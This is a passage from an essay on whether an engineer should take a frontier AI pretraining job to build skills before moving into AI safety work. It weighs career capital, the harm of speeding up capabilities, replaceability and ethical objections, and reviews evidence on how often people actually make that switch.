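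Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough either. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other fields, and who called entering AI safety their most complicated career move. yams and colleagues estimate that a capable experimenter hired from outside the field can need six months or more of further training. The engineer would shorten that training if she kept reading safety research during her three years.

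The 38 leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours were more encouraging about short preparation. Several thought that, outside technical research, one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship can be enough to get hired. The leaders had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understand AI, and working on pretraining would not help her meet any of these needs.

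Security is the clearest example of a scarce skill that the engineer could learn at a frontier company. Weronika Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the skills listed for AI safety and security jobs on 80,000 Hours' board between March 2023 and March 2026. Information security appeared in 49 per cent of the 645 listings at AI companies, software engineering in 39 per cent and research in 37 per cent. The board only lists jobs that 80,000 Hours considers promising, so these figures don't describe the companies' hiring overall. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds very few programmes that train people for AI security. If the engineer could get a security job at the company, she would learn a scarce skill while already working on safety.

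Zurek's figures also suggest that leadership jobs depend more on management than on technical skill. Of 349 leadership listings, 52 per cent had a tag for management, 9 per cent for research and 3 per cent for software engineering. The tags record only the most important skills for each job, so a director may still need to understand the technology. But someone who takes a pretraining job in the hope of later running a safety organisation should look for a chance to manage people there.

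### Does she need the training at all?

Some opponents of frontier work think that career capital is a poor reason to take the job. They argue that anyone who gets a machine learning research job at such selective companies could probably already do high-quality research elsewhere. They also think the companies are bad places to learn because teams are chaotic, turnover is high and there is little direct mentorship. Expert 1 in the anonymous survey disagrees and calls them "a great place to pick up good skills", especially for machine learning engineers and researchers. 80,000 Hours' review of frontier jobs supports this view on the general ground that people learn a huge amount in any high-performing team.

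An engineer who is good enough for a safety job today could still be twice as good after three years of practice. Passing the hiring bar therefore doesn't make the training worthless, but it is a reason to test whether she needs it. An offer from a pretraining team is recent evidence that she meets a demanding standard, and she could show it to safety employers before accepting. They might still turn her down, because a company with hundreds of engineers can hire someone for excellent code and let others choose the experiments, while a ten-person nonprofit may need her to choose them herself.

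Both sides may be describing the teaching on real teams accurately, though neither offers any measurements. Little mentorship would matter less to someone who learns by reading colleagues' code than to someone who needs a supervisor.

A fair test would compare people who all had frontier offers, some of whom accepted while others went to safety organisations or ordinary technology firms. Comparing former frontier employees with other applicants wouldn't settle the matter, because the frontier companies chose strong people to begin with. Safety employers could give everyone the same work test at the time of the offer and again two or three years later, and mark it without knowing where each person had worked. If most passed the first time, the objection would be largely right. If few passed at first and the frontier group then improved much more than the others, Expert 1 would be right. People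 who declined an offer might differ in motivation, but the first test would at least show whether they started with similar skill. Employers already have some of the tools for this. METR's general application form, for example, describes one to three work tests, ideally followed by a trial of one to four weeks.

### How the capital loses value

Some of what she learns will stop being useful. A trick for keeping one generation of models stable in training may be irrelevant to the next, and her knowledge of a company's internal practices starts to go out of date when she leaves. AI also now does much of the work that junior engineers used to learn from.

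Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are all self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent. The share of code that AI writes is also little evidence of who decided what to build, which may be the hardest part of an engineer's job.

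MATS Research's interviews suggest that automation makes experienced people more valuable and beginners less so. Senior engineers notice and fix an AI system's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept tangled code that someone later has to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. They also expected to place more value on strategic judgement, the ability to direct AI systems, and research taste, the sense for which experiments are worth running.

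Safety employers' preferences have begun to shift. In early 2024, most organisations wanted Iterators, and few showed much interest in "Connectors", people who bring original theoretical ideas to experimental work. By late 2025, they still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the daily running of experiments. These predictions come from a small group, and MATS has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. Still, a three-year plan made today has to allow for another change of that size.

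The earlier calculation changes a lot if the extra productivity from the job halves every two years after she leaves. With eight years left, her five years of safety work would be worth 7.8 instead of 10, and the break-even probability against starting in safety now would rise from 0.875 to 1.12. With 20 years left, it would rise from 0.61 to 1.02. Both probabilities are above 1, so she would do better to start in safety even if she were certain to switch later. If the extra productivity halved only every five years, the break-even probabilities would be 0.99 with eight years left and 0.86 with 20. With decay, the plan is still easy to justify only if her alternative is neutral work, in which case a 10 per cent chance of switching would be enough even with eight years left and the faster decay.

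Some knowledge gains value with time, however. Expert 8 recalls that mechanistic interpretability went from the edge of AI safety to a widely supported long-term bet within several years, and expects the same of subjects that now look like capabilities research, such as security and continuous learning (models that keep learning after training). The engineer would also use the company's newest AI systems before outsiders do, which is good practice if directing such systems becomes the main job. She should therefore prefer a team where she decides what to test over one where she mostly writes code to someone else's plan, though a new hire in pretraining may not be offered that choice.

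### Other places to learn

A fellowship gives her nearly the opposite of what a frontier job does. When yams and colleagues wrote, MATS paired its fellows with mentors for a research phase of about ten weeks, which is enough to earn a reference that safety employers know how to interpret. But many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which bases the figure on its author's unpublished research. Employers also told MATS Research that three months is often too short to show whether someone can work independently, and that fellows need more practice in large production codebases. The engineer would get plenty of that practice in pretraining. Since fellows don't get it, someone with two years of ordinary software work may already have an advantage over many of them.

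Academic groups offer longer projects and more freedom to choose them. According to yams and colleagues, academics treat the transformer, the design behind current language models, as one of several promising approaches to AI, whereas frontier companies and most small safety organisations concentrate on it. Knowing several approaches would be useful if the field changed direction. But a university is a much worse place than a frontier company to learn how to run a very large training job.

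She can gain general engineering experience in many places. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours repeatedly recommended startups for gaining engineering experience and learning to move fast, and METR's cloud job shows that years at an ordinary technology firm can lead directly to a job at a safety organisation. She could also publish side projects more freely if her employer had no frontier model secrets to protect.

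Even inside knowledge of frontier developers is available outside a capabilities job. UK AISI offers members of its control team "privileged insight into control measures across several frontier developers", along with access to models before release. In some respects, that is a broader view than she would get on any one company's pretraining team. The job requires the ability to run complex research projects independently, though UK AISI leaves the level of seniority open. If she got the job, she would have less reason to learn the same things in pretraining. She would still miss practice on the very largest training runs and the advantage a company's own engineers have in getting its safety implementation jobs.

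## What the capabilities work costs before the switch

The engineer would learn pretraining by doing it, and if she did it well, her employer would finish each new model a little sooner. The break-even calculation above was based on a guess that a year of this work undoes a quarter of a year of safety work. A better estimate would require knowing how much one person speeds up AI and how much the lost time matters.

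Nobody knows when dangerous AI systems will arrive, but the earlier they do, the fewer problems safety researchers will have solved and the less time legislators will have had to write rules. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* points out that if AGI came in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world would have eight or eighteen more years of progress in fields such as science and philosophy, which might produce new ways of handling the risks.

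80,000 Hours suggests that one company's progress may also push its rivals to race, or help them directly when insights leak. But companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so one company's gain may be partly another's loss. An improvement that arrives a year early won't bring AGI a full year closer, because building chip factories and raising money also take time.

### Bottleneck work and product work

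Capabilities jobs differ greatly in how much they hasten AGI. The engineer's job is the kind of bottleneck work that Expert 6 warns about in the 80,000 Hours survey. This work includes designing better models, improving optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model during training) and doing arithmetic with fewer digits. Some of it matters less than it seems, because a trick may only work on today's hardware or another team may be about to find it. Expert 6 thinks publicly disclosed bottleneck work is probably harmful on balance, "but not obviously so". Secrecy can reduce the harm, but companies may not keep the work secret.

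In its review of frontier jobs, 80,000 Hours similarly thinks that training larger models on more data speeds up transformative AI the most, while fine-tuning finished models and building applications speed it up less. Product work also contributes indirectly, because good products attract investment that can pay for the next training run, so a very successful application could hasten AGI more than a minor improvement in pretraining.

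The review dates from August 2024, and part of this division is now out of date. The following month OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and other companies soon adopted the approach. An engineer who scales up reinforcement learning today is doing bottleneck work, unlike one who connects a finished model to a customer's database. This is a problem for the work-first plan, because skills from reinforcement learning probably carry over to safety better than those from other capabilities work.

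### One researcher in 6,000

Expert 8 estimated one person's contribution. Around 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so one more researcher would be an increase of 1/6,000. If progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers, a year of one person's work brings future AI forward by about an hour and a half. Expert 8 expects this effect to be much smaller than the safety benefits of what that person learns and the influence she might gain. This conclusion also relies on the belief that shortening timelines today does little harm to safety. Expert 8 doesn't extend the argument to large companies or funders, whose choices affect far more than one job.

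An hour and a half matters because the whole world would lose it. Suppose one more year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, a year of the engineer's work would then cause about 13,000 deaths in expectation.

The same stakes also make safety work more valuable. Suppose 2,000 people work full-time on catastrophic risk from AI, which is another round guess, and that a year of their combined progress is worth as much as a year's delay. One more person of average ability would add 1/2,000 to that progress and save 40,000 lives a year in expectation. A year of capabilities work would then do a third as much harm as a year of safety work does good. In the earlier model, this makes h 0.33, close to the original guess of 0.25.

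People who reject the equal exchange rate will get a different answer. Expert 1 broadly supports junior people taking these jobs, but says the advice would probably change for someone highly confident that advancing capabilities is extremely bad, especially if a month of capabilities progress does much more harm than a month of alignment progress does good. If the harm were five times the good, h would be 1.67.

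The conference count is also a poor guide to how many people drive frontier AI today. The field has grown since 2021, which would make each person's share smaller. But most of the authors counted were not improving the training of large models, and Expert 6 wouldn't count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work. Mowshowitz estimates that the people who directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways number in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands.

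The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups, with the same equal exchange rate and 2,000 safety workers. The figures in the last column apply if safety work matters for eight more years, she spends three of them in capabilities, and her alternative is neutral work.

| Who produces the progress | How much sooner AI arrives per year of her work | Harm per year (h) | Break-even probability |
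|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 researchers | 1.5 hours | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| A team of 300 produces a tenth of it | 2.9 hours | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 1,500 researchers | 5.8 hours | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| A team of 300 produces all of it | 29 hours | 6.67 | above 1 |

The last row is unrealistic, since no single team produces all frontier progress. The second row seems to describe one company's pretraining team more reasonably, and it doubles the harm in Expert 8's estimate. She could still justify the job if she had no route into safety and a fair chance of switching later. If she could start in safety now, an h of 0.67 would leave the plan no better than the direct path even if she were certain to switch.

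These figures assume that a larger team makes proportionally more progress, which may be wrong. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers considered a scenario of faster AI research, and most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on progress. If chips are scarcer than people, a new researcher mostly joins a queue for them. If a team that is 10 per cent larger makes only 3 per cent more progress, h falls by 70 per cent in every row. However, an engineer who makes pretraining use less compute shortens the queue for everyone, so this discount should be smaller for her than for a colleague who brings more ideas to test.

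Individual contributions also vary widely around the average. Expert 9 believes that the best researchers and engineers contribute large amounts of total progress on their own. If 5 per cent of a group produced half of its progress, each of them would contribute ten times the average, and everyone else would contribute about half the average. A new engineer probably starts in the larger group, but companies select carefully, so her chance of ending up in the top 5 per cent is probably better than one in twenty. Talent would also make her later safety work more valuable, if she made the switch.

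Rare discoveries affect the average even more. Expert 11 considers an employee whose discovery would bring AGI forward by six months. At Expert 8's rate, that equals 3,000 years of ordinary work, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of making such a discovery during her three years would double the expected harm. Expert 11 says she could keep the discovery from her employer. That might be hard, because her plan depends on impressing colleagues with her work.

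### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Many people apply to frontier companies, so a candidate may think that refusing a job would change nothing because someone else would take it. William MacAskill, the philosopher who cofounded 80,000 Hours, has made a similar argument about lucrative careers that do some harm. A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, which studies practical ethics, suggests that this argument is why he didn't treat the harm as a further reason to choose a less harmful career. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran's view that the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not undo the damage by giving away everything they had ever earned.

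If the company would otherwise hire someone 90 per cent as productive as the engineer, her presence would add only a tenth of her work, and the harm in the second row would drop from 0.67 to 0.07.

80,000 Hours doesn't find the argument very strong. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is still evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent. If so, another capable person in the field increases the total amount of work done, whoever gets a particular job. The runner-up may well join a rival and do similar work there. If there were an even chance that either this would happen or the job would stay empty without her, hiring her would add 55 per cent of her work to the total, and h would be 0.37.

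Nobody has good estimates of these chances, and 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It seems reasonable to discount the harm somewhat for replaceability, but not to zero.

A candidate who argues that someone else would take the capabilities job anyway should apply the same reasoning to safety jobs. Someone else would probably fill a junior safety post too, but experienced safety researchers are much harder to replace. This strengthens the case for taking the capabilities job first, because others could more easily do the junior safety work she puts off than the senior work she hopes to do later.

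### Could faster progress now be safer?

Some people argue that speeding up AI today might reduce the risk. Suppose the computing power available for AI triples every year while research on how to use it stands still. A company that discovers a crucial training method after two years can immediately apply it to nine times as much computing power, and capabilities may jump before anyone has time to adapt. This unused potential is called a *hardware overhang*. If the company had found the method earlier, progress would have been more gradual, and researchers could have studied systems that resembled the dangerous ones but were not yet dangerous.

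Expert 6 argues that if companies spend more on training now, they will have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is near. The world might then have longer with almost-AGI systems, which would draw attention to alignment and make it easier to study by experiment. Expert 4 adds that if AGI arrives soon, fewer organisations may be building it at the critical moment.

These benefits have limits. Expert 6 accepts that higher spending usually brings some bottleneck work with it, that much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, and that the alignment field is growing partly on its own. The argument also depends on computing power growing independently of progress in AI. If impressive models lead investors to pay for more chips, faster progress increases the supply of computing power it was supposed to use up. And if a missing method is the only thing holding AGI back,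 finding it sooner brings AGI sooner.

OpenAI has argued that developing and releasing AI quickly gives society more chance to adapt. 80,000 Hours replies that Altman's large ventures in computing power undermine this reasoning in OpenAI's case, though the general argument could still be right. The argument should mainly make the engineer less sure of h. She would need considerable confidence in the overhang theory to conclude that her work does no harm.

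A different argument for speed depends on her employer: if one company is unusually responsible, helping it stay ahead of reckless rivals might make everyone safer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models, defends a qualified version. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judges that the company is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks it has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction. Expert 9 calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI for the sake of "friendly" companies.

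### Doing harm in order to do good later

Some people would consider the job wrong even if the later good exceeded the harm. A 2013 discussion of harmful careers from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, compares them to bombing a military target near civilians. Killing 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others doesn't seem right, because most people think that causing harm weighs more than producing an equal benefit. On this view, reaching the break-even probability isn't enough to justify taking the job.

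80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises that, in the vast majority of cases, people should avoid careers that directly cause serious harm, even if they care only about consequences and expect that someone else would otherwise take the job. People tend to overestimate the good they will do, particularly when they also gain money or status, and they may overlook damage to their reputation. 80,000 Hours' rough impression is that many philosophers would permit a serious harm if the benefit were 100 times larger, though some would require only 10 times and others more than 1,000. If the harm is a side effect, two to five times might be enough.

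The expected good from the engineer's plan is well short of 100 times the harm. In the case with eight years left, neutral work as the alternative and an even chance of switching, her expected safety work is worth five times the harm if she is one of 6,000 researchers, 2.5 times if her team of 300 produces a tenth of the progress, and 1.25 times if she is one of 1,500. In a similar comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that a person who works in finance and donates a quarter of a $200,000 salary does over 50 times as much good through the donations as harm through the job. It still didn't think that this alone settled the matter.

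So she has to rely on the lower standard for side effects, and it's debatable whether that standard applies to her. She doesn't want AI to arrive sooner, and she would learn just as much if her employer threw her results away. But the purpose of the job is to make pretraining faster, and she would work toward that every day. The people she puts at risk also haven't consented. 80,000 Hours treats a lack of consent as a reason to refuse when the benefit is less than 100 times the harm, although it leaves room for exceptions.

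Mowshowitz objects most strongly to people who share his fear of AI and still take jobs building it. He considers it indefensible for them to advance the frontier at OpenAI or DeepMind for the sake of career capital or influence. He thinks they can gain AI experience at many other places that do far less damage. But he thinks it is reasonable to take a role on a genuine safety team, or to consider a job at Anthropic after careful investigation, if the person will leave immediately when asked to do something harmful.

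Others come closer to saying that people should never take these jobs. Expert 5 tells readers to make sure their work doesn't contribute to humanity's destruction, "or don't work". Expert 3 follows a rule of thumb not to advance capabilities, and also thinks conscientious people would have a good influence on the field if they all refused this work until alignment had improved. Each person who accepts a job weakens that effect, even if she contributes little to the models.

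The usual reply is that a ban on all harm would rule out almost every career. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a doctor who will eventually make a fatal mistake but shouldn't avoid medicine for that reason. Its extreme example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jewish workers. These examples show that an absolute rule is too strict, but they do less to justify the engineer's job. Patients accept the risk of a doctor's mistakes, and Schindler protected his workers while he ran the factories and deliberately kept production low. The engineer would have to do her harmful work well and would help nobody until she left.

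Carlsmith also thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too purist about safety work that happens to speed up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. He thinks a person can do good inside a harmful institution if her own work pushes in a better direction. If it doesn't, he expects her to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. A pretraining engineer at a frontier company can't point to such work until she switches to safety, while a safety researcher there can from her first day.

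## How often people move from capabilities to safety

With eight years left, the engineer needs about an 88 per cent chance of switching if she could start in safety now, and a far lower chance if her alternative is neutral work. She can estimate her chance by introspection, but her estimate would be more accurate if she also knew how often people with the same plan had switched.

To measure how often people follow through, researchers would have to record people's plans when they join frontier companies, then check several years later what those who planned to move to safety are doing. If researchers asked about the plans only afterwards, someone who drifted into safety work after six years might remember having always intended it, and someone who stayed in pretraining might forget ever meaning to leave.

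Nobody seems to have published a study of how often people who take capabilities jobs later move to safety work. Surveys of the effective altruism and AI safety communities may partly answer this, but only if the same people reported their plans and, years later, their jobs. Studies of how AI researchers change subjects and employers had other purposes, and their data rarely distinguish safety work from other work.

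### Tracking careers through papers

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) labels authors each year as AI, systems or theory, according to where they published most, and records a migration when an author's label changes from one active year to the next. It has no safety category, so someone who moved from training methods to alignment would count as an AI researcher throughout. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) measures how much authors' topics shift within five broad areas of AI, such as web search and information retrieval. A researcher could move from capabilities to safety within any of them.

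*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve large conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations took place within either the safety community or the ethics community. Researchers could probably add a capabilities category to the study's safety and ethics labels, which could help them find safety authors who used to publish on capabilities.

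But this method would miss many people like the engineer, who might publish nothing during three years of confidential work. If she had no earlier papers either, she would look like a newcomer to research when she published her first safety paper. And if she joined a government institute and wrote only confidential reports, she would not appear at all.

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of changes of employer. It used papers from 2000 to 2020 to reconstruct the careers of 60,701 AI researchers, each observed for at least five years. About 8 per cent, or 4,751 people, moved from academia to a company, while 89 per cent stayed in academia throughout. Fewer people moved from companies to universities, and Jurowetzki and colleagues suggest that some of them had tried industry and disliked it. These moves are the closest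 thing in the data to leaving a company for work in the public interest, but a university post isn't necessarily a safety role, and the study doesn't report separate statistics for people who returned to academia.

### Where people go when they leave

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of the people in these roles who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

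At least 60 per cent went to another large AI developer. Nolan doesn't say where the other 40 per cent went and never mentions safety organisations. Those people may have gone to startups, universities, ordinary technology firms or safety nonprofits. It is unclear whether Zeki counted the nonprofits separately.

We also can't assume that the 60 per cent all stayed in capabilities. Zeki's figures would show only a move between rivals, whether someone left a DeepMind product team for an alignment team at Anthropic or left safety research at DeepMind to work on pretraining at OpenAI. The reasons given for the departures don't suggest that many people left for safety work. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

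Zeki could probably answer more of the question with the data it has. It already sorts people by expertise, and found that 19.2 per cent of the people leaving DeepMind specialised in large language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text), compared with 15.6 per cent of those joining. If it also identified alignment and security specialists, it could at least show whether they were moving in the same direction as everyone else.

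### How long people stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, estimated from LinkedIn profiles that 80 per cent of employees at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. The Anthropic figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 (TechRepublic, *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so some dates will be wrong or missing. Retention is also difficult to judge at Anthropic and OpenAI because they were still fairly small and had short histories, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

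Someone who intends to stay for three years should still be there after two, so high two-year retention doesn't show that people abandon the work-first plan. It does allow a rough estimate of how many could have moved to independent safety organisations. If people left DeepMind at a constant rate, the 78 per cent remaining after two years would fall to 69 per cent after three, so 31 per cent would have left. If 40 per cent of those who left went somewhere other than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, at most about 12 per cent of the original group could have joined independent safety organisations within three years. The estimate is loose because it applies destinations from 2025 and 2026 to people who joined several years earlier.

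SignalFire's retention figures also leave out moves within a company. If the engineer moved from pretraining to her employer's alignment team, her LinkedIn profile might show the same employer and job title, and SignalFire would count her as retained.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio of departures to Anthropic to moves the other way was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire expected part of this because Anthropic was a popular new startup and DeepMind had more staff to lose. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety also attracted some of them. But an engineer who moves from one pretraining team to another is still working on capabilities, even if she chose the new company because she thinks it is more careful.

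### Why examples can't give a rate

Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 technical staff at frontier companies are publicly known to have switched to safety work. These numbers, like the others in the table below, are invented. The switchers would be 1 per cent of the staff, but most of the 5,000 never intended to switch. If only 100 held the work-first plan, and all 50 switchers were among those 100, the follow-through rate would be 50 per cent.

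| Invented case | Switches | People | Share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Only staff who held the plan, if all 50 switchers held it | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Only staff who held the plan, if 10 of the switchers held it | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| As in the row above, without 40 people who joined too recently to be due to leave | 10 | 60 | 17% |

All four rows are consistent with the same 50 examples. The 12 per cent estimate for DeepMind is no more informative about people with the plan. If they made up 2 per cent of new staff, all of them could have left for a safety nonprofit within three years without pushing the total above 12 per cent.

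The adjustment for recent joiners could be very large at real companies. Nolan reports figures from Zeki that show research and engineering headcount growing by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. After three years of growth at those rates, at least 94 per cent of these staff at Anthropic and 87 per cent at OpenAI would have been there for less than three years. Most people who planned to leave after three years would not yet have reached that point, so their continued employment is very weak evidence about whether they will leave.

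Well-known examples are also unlikely to be typical. A researcher who resigns and publishes a warning is more likely to attract press coverage than one who transfers quietly to her company's alignment team. Journalists have even less reason to write about an engineer who meant to leave in 2024 and is still working on pretraining. A list of known switches may therefore miss many people who moved to safety. It may still make readers too confident in the plan, because it leaves out those who intended to move and never did.

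80,000 Hours writes that there are "dozens of examples of current and former frontier employees" using their expertise and influence to shape the future of AI. Its examples include current OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company, and the two former employees it names had worked on governance and policy. None of them shows a move from capabilities to safety. Even if all of the dozens did, we couldn't calculate a follow-through rate without knowing how many other people had meant to make the move. 80,000 Hours uses the examples to argue that frontier employees can have influence, which they do support, and doesn't present them as a rate.

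The same limitation applies to some academic counts. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) includes a finding by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that 221 professors at North American universities accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. Calculating a rate would also require the number of professors who could have accepted one. Jurowetzki and colleagues give a total, so their 8 per cent is a share of the researchers they observed, but they did not know which academics had planned to leave.

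### Moves out of safety

People also leave safety work. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports that the company had employed about 30 people on the safety of AGI, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. The estimate comes from one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who described those leaving as "sort of individually giving up". It can't show how many stopped working on safety, because it counts people who left the company, and at least one senior researcher among them went to Anthropic.

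After OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, some remaining staff joined other teams where they could continue similar projects. A study based on team names might wrongly record them as having left safety work.

If the engineer joined a team that lost nearly half its members within months, she might well leave too. The earlier model, however, assumes that once she switches, she stays in safety for as long as the work matters.

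In a 2024 MATS survey of its former fellows, one of the 72 respondents (1.4 per cent) was working on AI capabilities. Two others gave the same answer in September 2024, too late for the published statistics. Adding them would bring the figure to 4.1 per cent, but MATS considers that misleading because several other alumni also replied late.

MATS published these three people's descriptions of their jobs. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, another was working on both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was involved with startups intended to improve AI safety. So after training for safety work, at least one of them, and arguably two, had taken a job much like the one the engineer was offered. They may have planned to do capabilities work first and safety work later, but no such plan appears in their descriptions.

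### People who started in safety

The same survey shows what happened to people who tried to enter safety directly. It covered the first four MATS programmes, from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. MATS reported that 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment or related control research, 49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent independently. Independent research can be precarious. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

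Only 46 per cent of the alumni replied, which implies that there were about 157 alumni. The true share doing alignment work would be 36 per cent if none of the others were doing it and 90 per cent if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field probably have less reason to answer a survey about it, so 78 per cent may well be too high.

More recent figures from MATS look similar. In a 2025 recruitment post, MATS wrote that 80 per cent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and it gave a share of about 80 per cent again in its announcement for summer 2026. MATS didn't explain its method in the 2025 post, but when asked about the earlier survey, it said that it was separately researching where each former fellow worked, which was usually public information. The 80 per cent figure might therefore depend less on who chooses to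 answer.

Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest caution about the surveys. MATS reported that 61 per cent of the fellows in its spring 2024 extension, a longer stay for some participants, were working full-time on AI safety within about five months, and that another 22 per cent were doing some safety-related work. According to an analysis of a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part, so the results should be treated as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

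Comparing the 80 per cent with a follow-through rate wouldn't show that starting in safety keeps people there, because MATS selects people who want to do safety research and already show some ability at it. The same MATS analysis records about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for the summer 2026 programme. The engineer may be as capable as the people who got places, but she doesn't have one, and many of them might have stayed in safety without the programme.

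The alumni figures point to a weakness in the earlier model, in which anyone who starts in safety is certain to stay. Suppose the chance of leaving reduces the expected value of the direct path by a fifth. With eight years left, the break-even probability falls from 0.875 to 0.715, which helps the case for pretraining. But if people who switch later are equally likely to leave, their safety work also loses a fifth of its expected value. The break-even probability then rises to 0.89, because the benefit of safety work falls on both paths while the harm from the capabilities years stays the same. Attrition would favour the work-first plan only if people who came to safety later were more likely to stay.

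### A study that would settle the question

A proper study would begin before people start their jobs. Career advisers, fellowships and university groups could invite anyone with a capabilities offer from a frontier company to take part. Participants would record whether they intend to move to safety, by when, which jobs would count, and how likely they think they are to do it. An academic group independent of the companies should hold the answers, since few people would tell an employer that they plan to leave. The organisers would also need to recruit outside safety circles, because people with no friends or advisers in the field may follow through less often.

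The study should also follow people who declined frontier job offers in order to start in safety, to see how many stay, and people who accepted such offers without planning to switch, to see how many move into safety anyway. If 20 per cent of people who planned to switch did so within five years, and 15 per cent of people without a plan did too, having a plan would have made little difference.

Matching can make such comparisons fairer. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each academic who moved to industry with a similar one who stayed, using field, publications, citations and gender. They then gave the one who stayed an artificial moving date, after the same number of years, and compared what happened to the two afterwards. Investigators could likewise match an engineer who takes a capabilities job first with someone of similar experience who went straight into safety. Matching would not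 remove differences in motivation, so they should ask about motives at the start.

Participants would then report every year for at least five years. They should describe the work they do, so that the study counts transfers within a company. Two people who don't know the participants' original plans would classify each description as capabilities, safety or neither. If someone stopped replying, the investigators could look for a public profile. They should also publish how much the results would change if all the missing people had switched, and if they had all stayed.

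The main result would be the share of people who had switched after one year, two years and so on. Survival analysis, which Jurowetzki and colleagues used to study moves into industry, can include recent joiners without treating them as people who failed to switch. The investigators should count people who changed their minds, for instance because they came to think AI was less dangerous, separately from both those who switched and those who wanted to leave but never did.

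A yearly questionnaire might make people more likely to switch to safety by reminding them of their plan. To measure this effect, the investigators could contact a randomly chosen half of the group every year and the other half only at the end.

The study could be useful with 100 people who held the plan. If half of them followed through, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points in either direction. A rate near 30 per cent would support the plan for many people whose alternative is neutral work, but count heavily against it for people who could start in safety now. The investigators could also check whether participants who gave themselves a 90 per cent chance of switching switched more often than those who said 50 per cent. That would help the engineer judge how much to trust her own estimate.

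The main drawback is that a study started now wouldn't have its first three-year results until late 2029, after the dates by which some forecasters expect AI to replace human researchers. A faster version could use plans people have already written down. For example, the 2024 MATS survey included questions about alumni's career plans and how they were weighing immediate impact against building experience. Fellowship applications and notes from career advice sessions probably contain more such statements.

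With permission from those involved, investigators could first list everyone who described a work-first plan in 2022 or 2023, and only then find out where they work today. The sample would include only people already in touch with safety organisations, and it might be small. But even 30 people would be enough to distinguish a follow-through rate of 20 per cent from the 88 per cent the engineer needs if she could start in safety now.

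## Documented switches and what they show

The table compares the best-known cases of people who left capabilities work. These cases can show why people left and whether what they learned there was useful afterwards, but not how often people who plan to switch to safety work do so.

| Who | Work before | Planned to switch? | What prompted the move | Capital used | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
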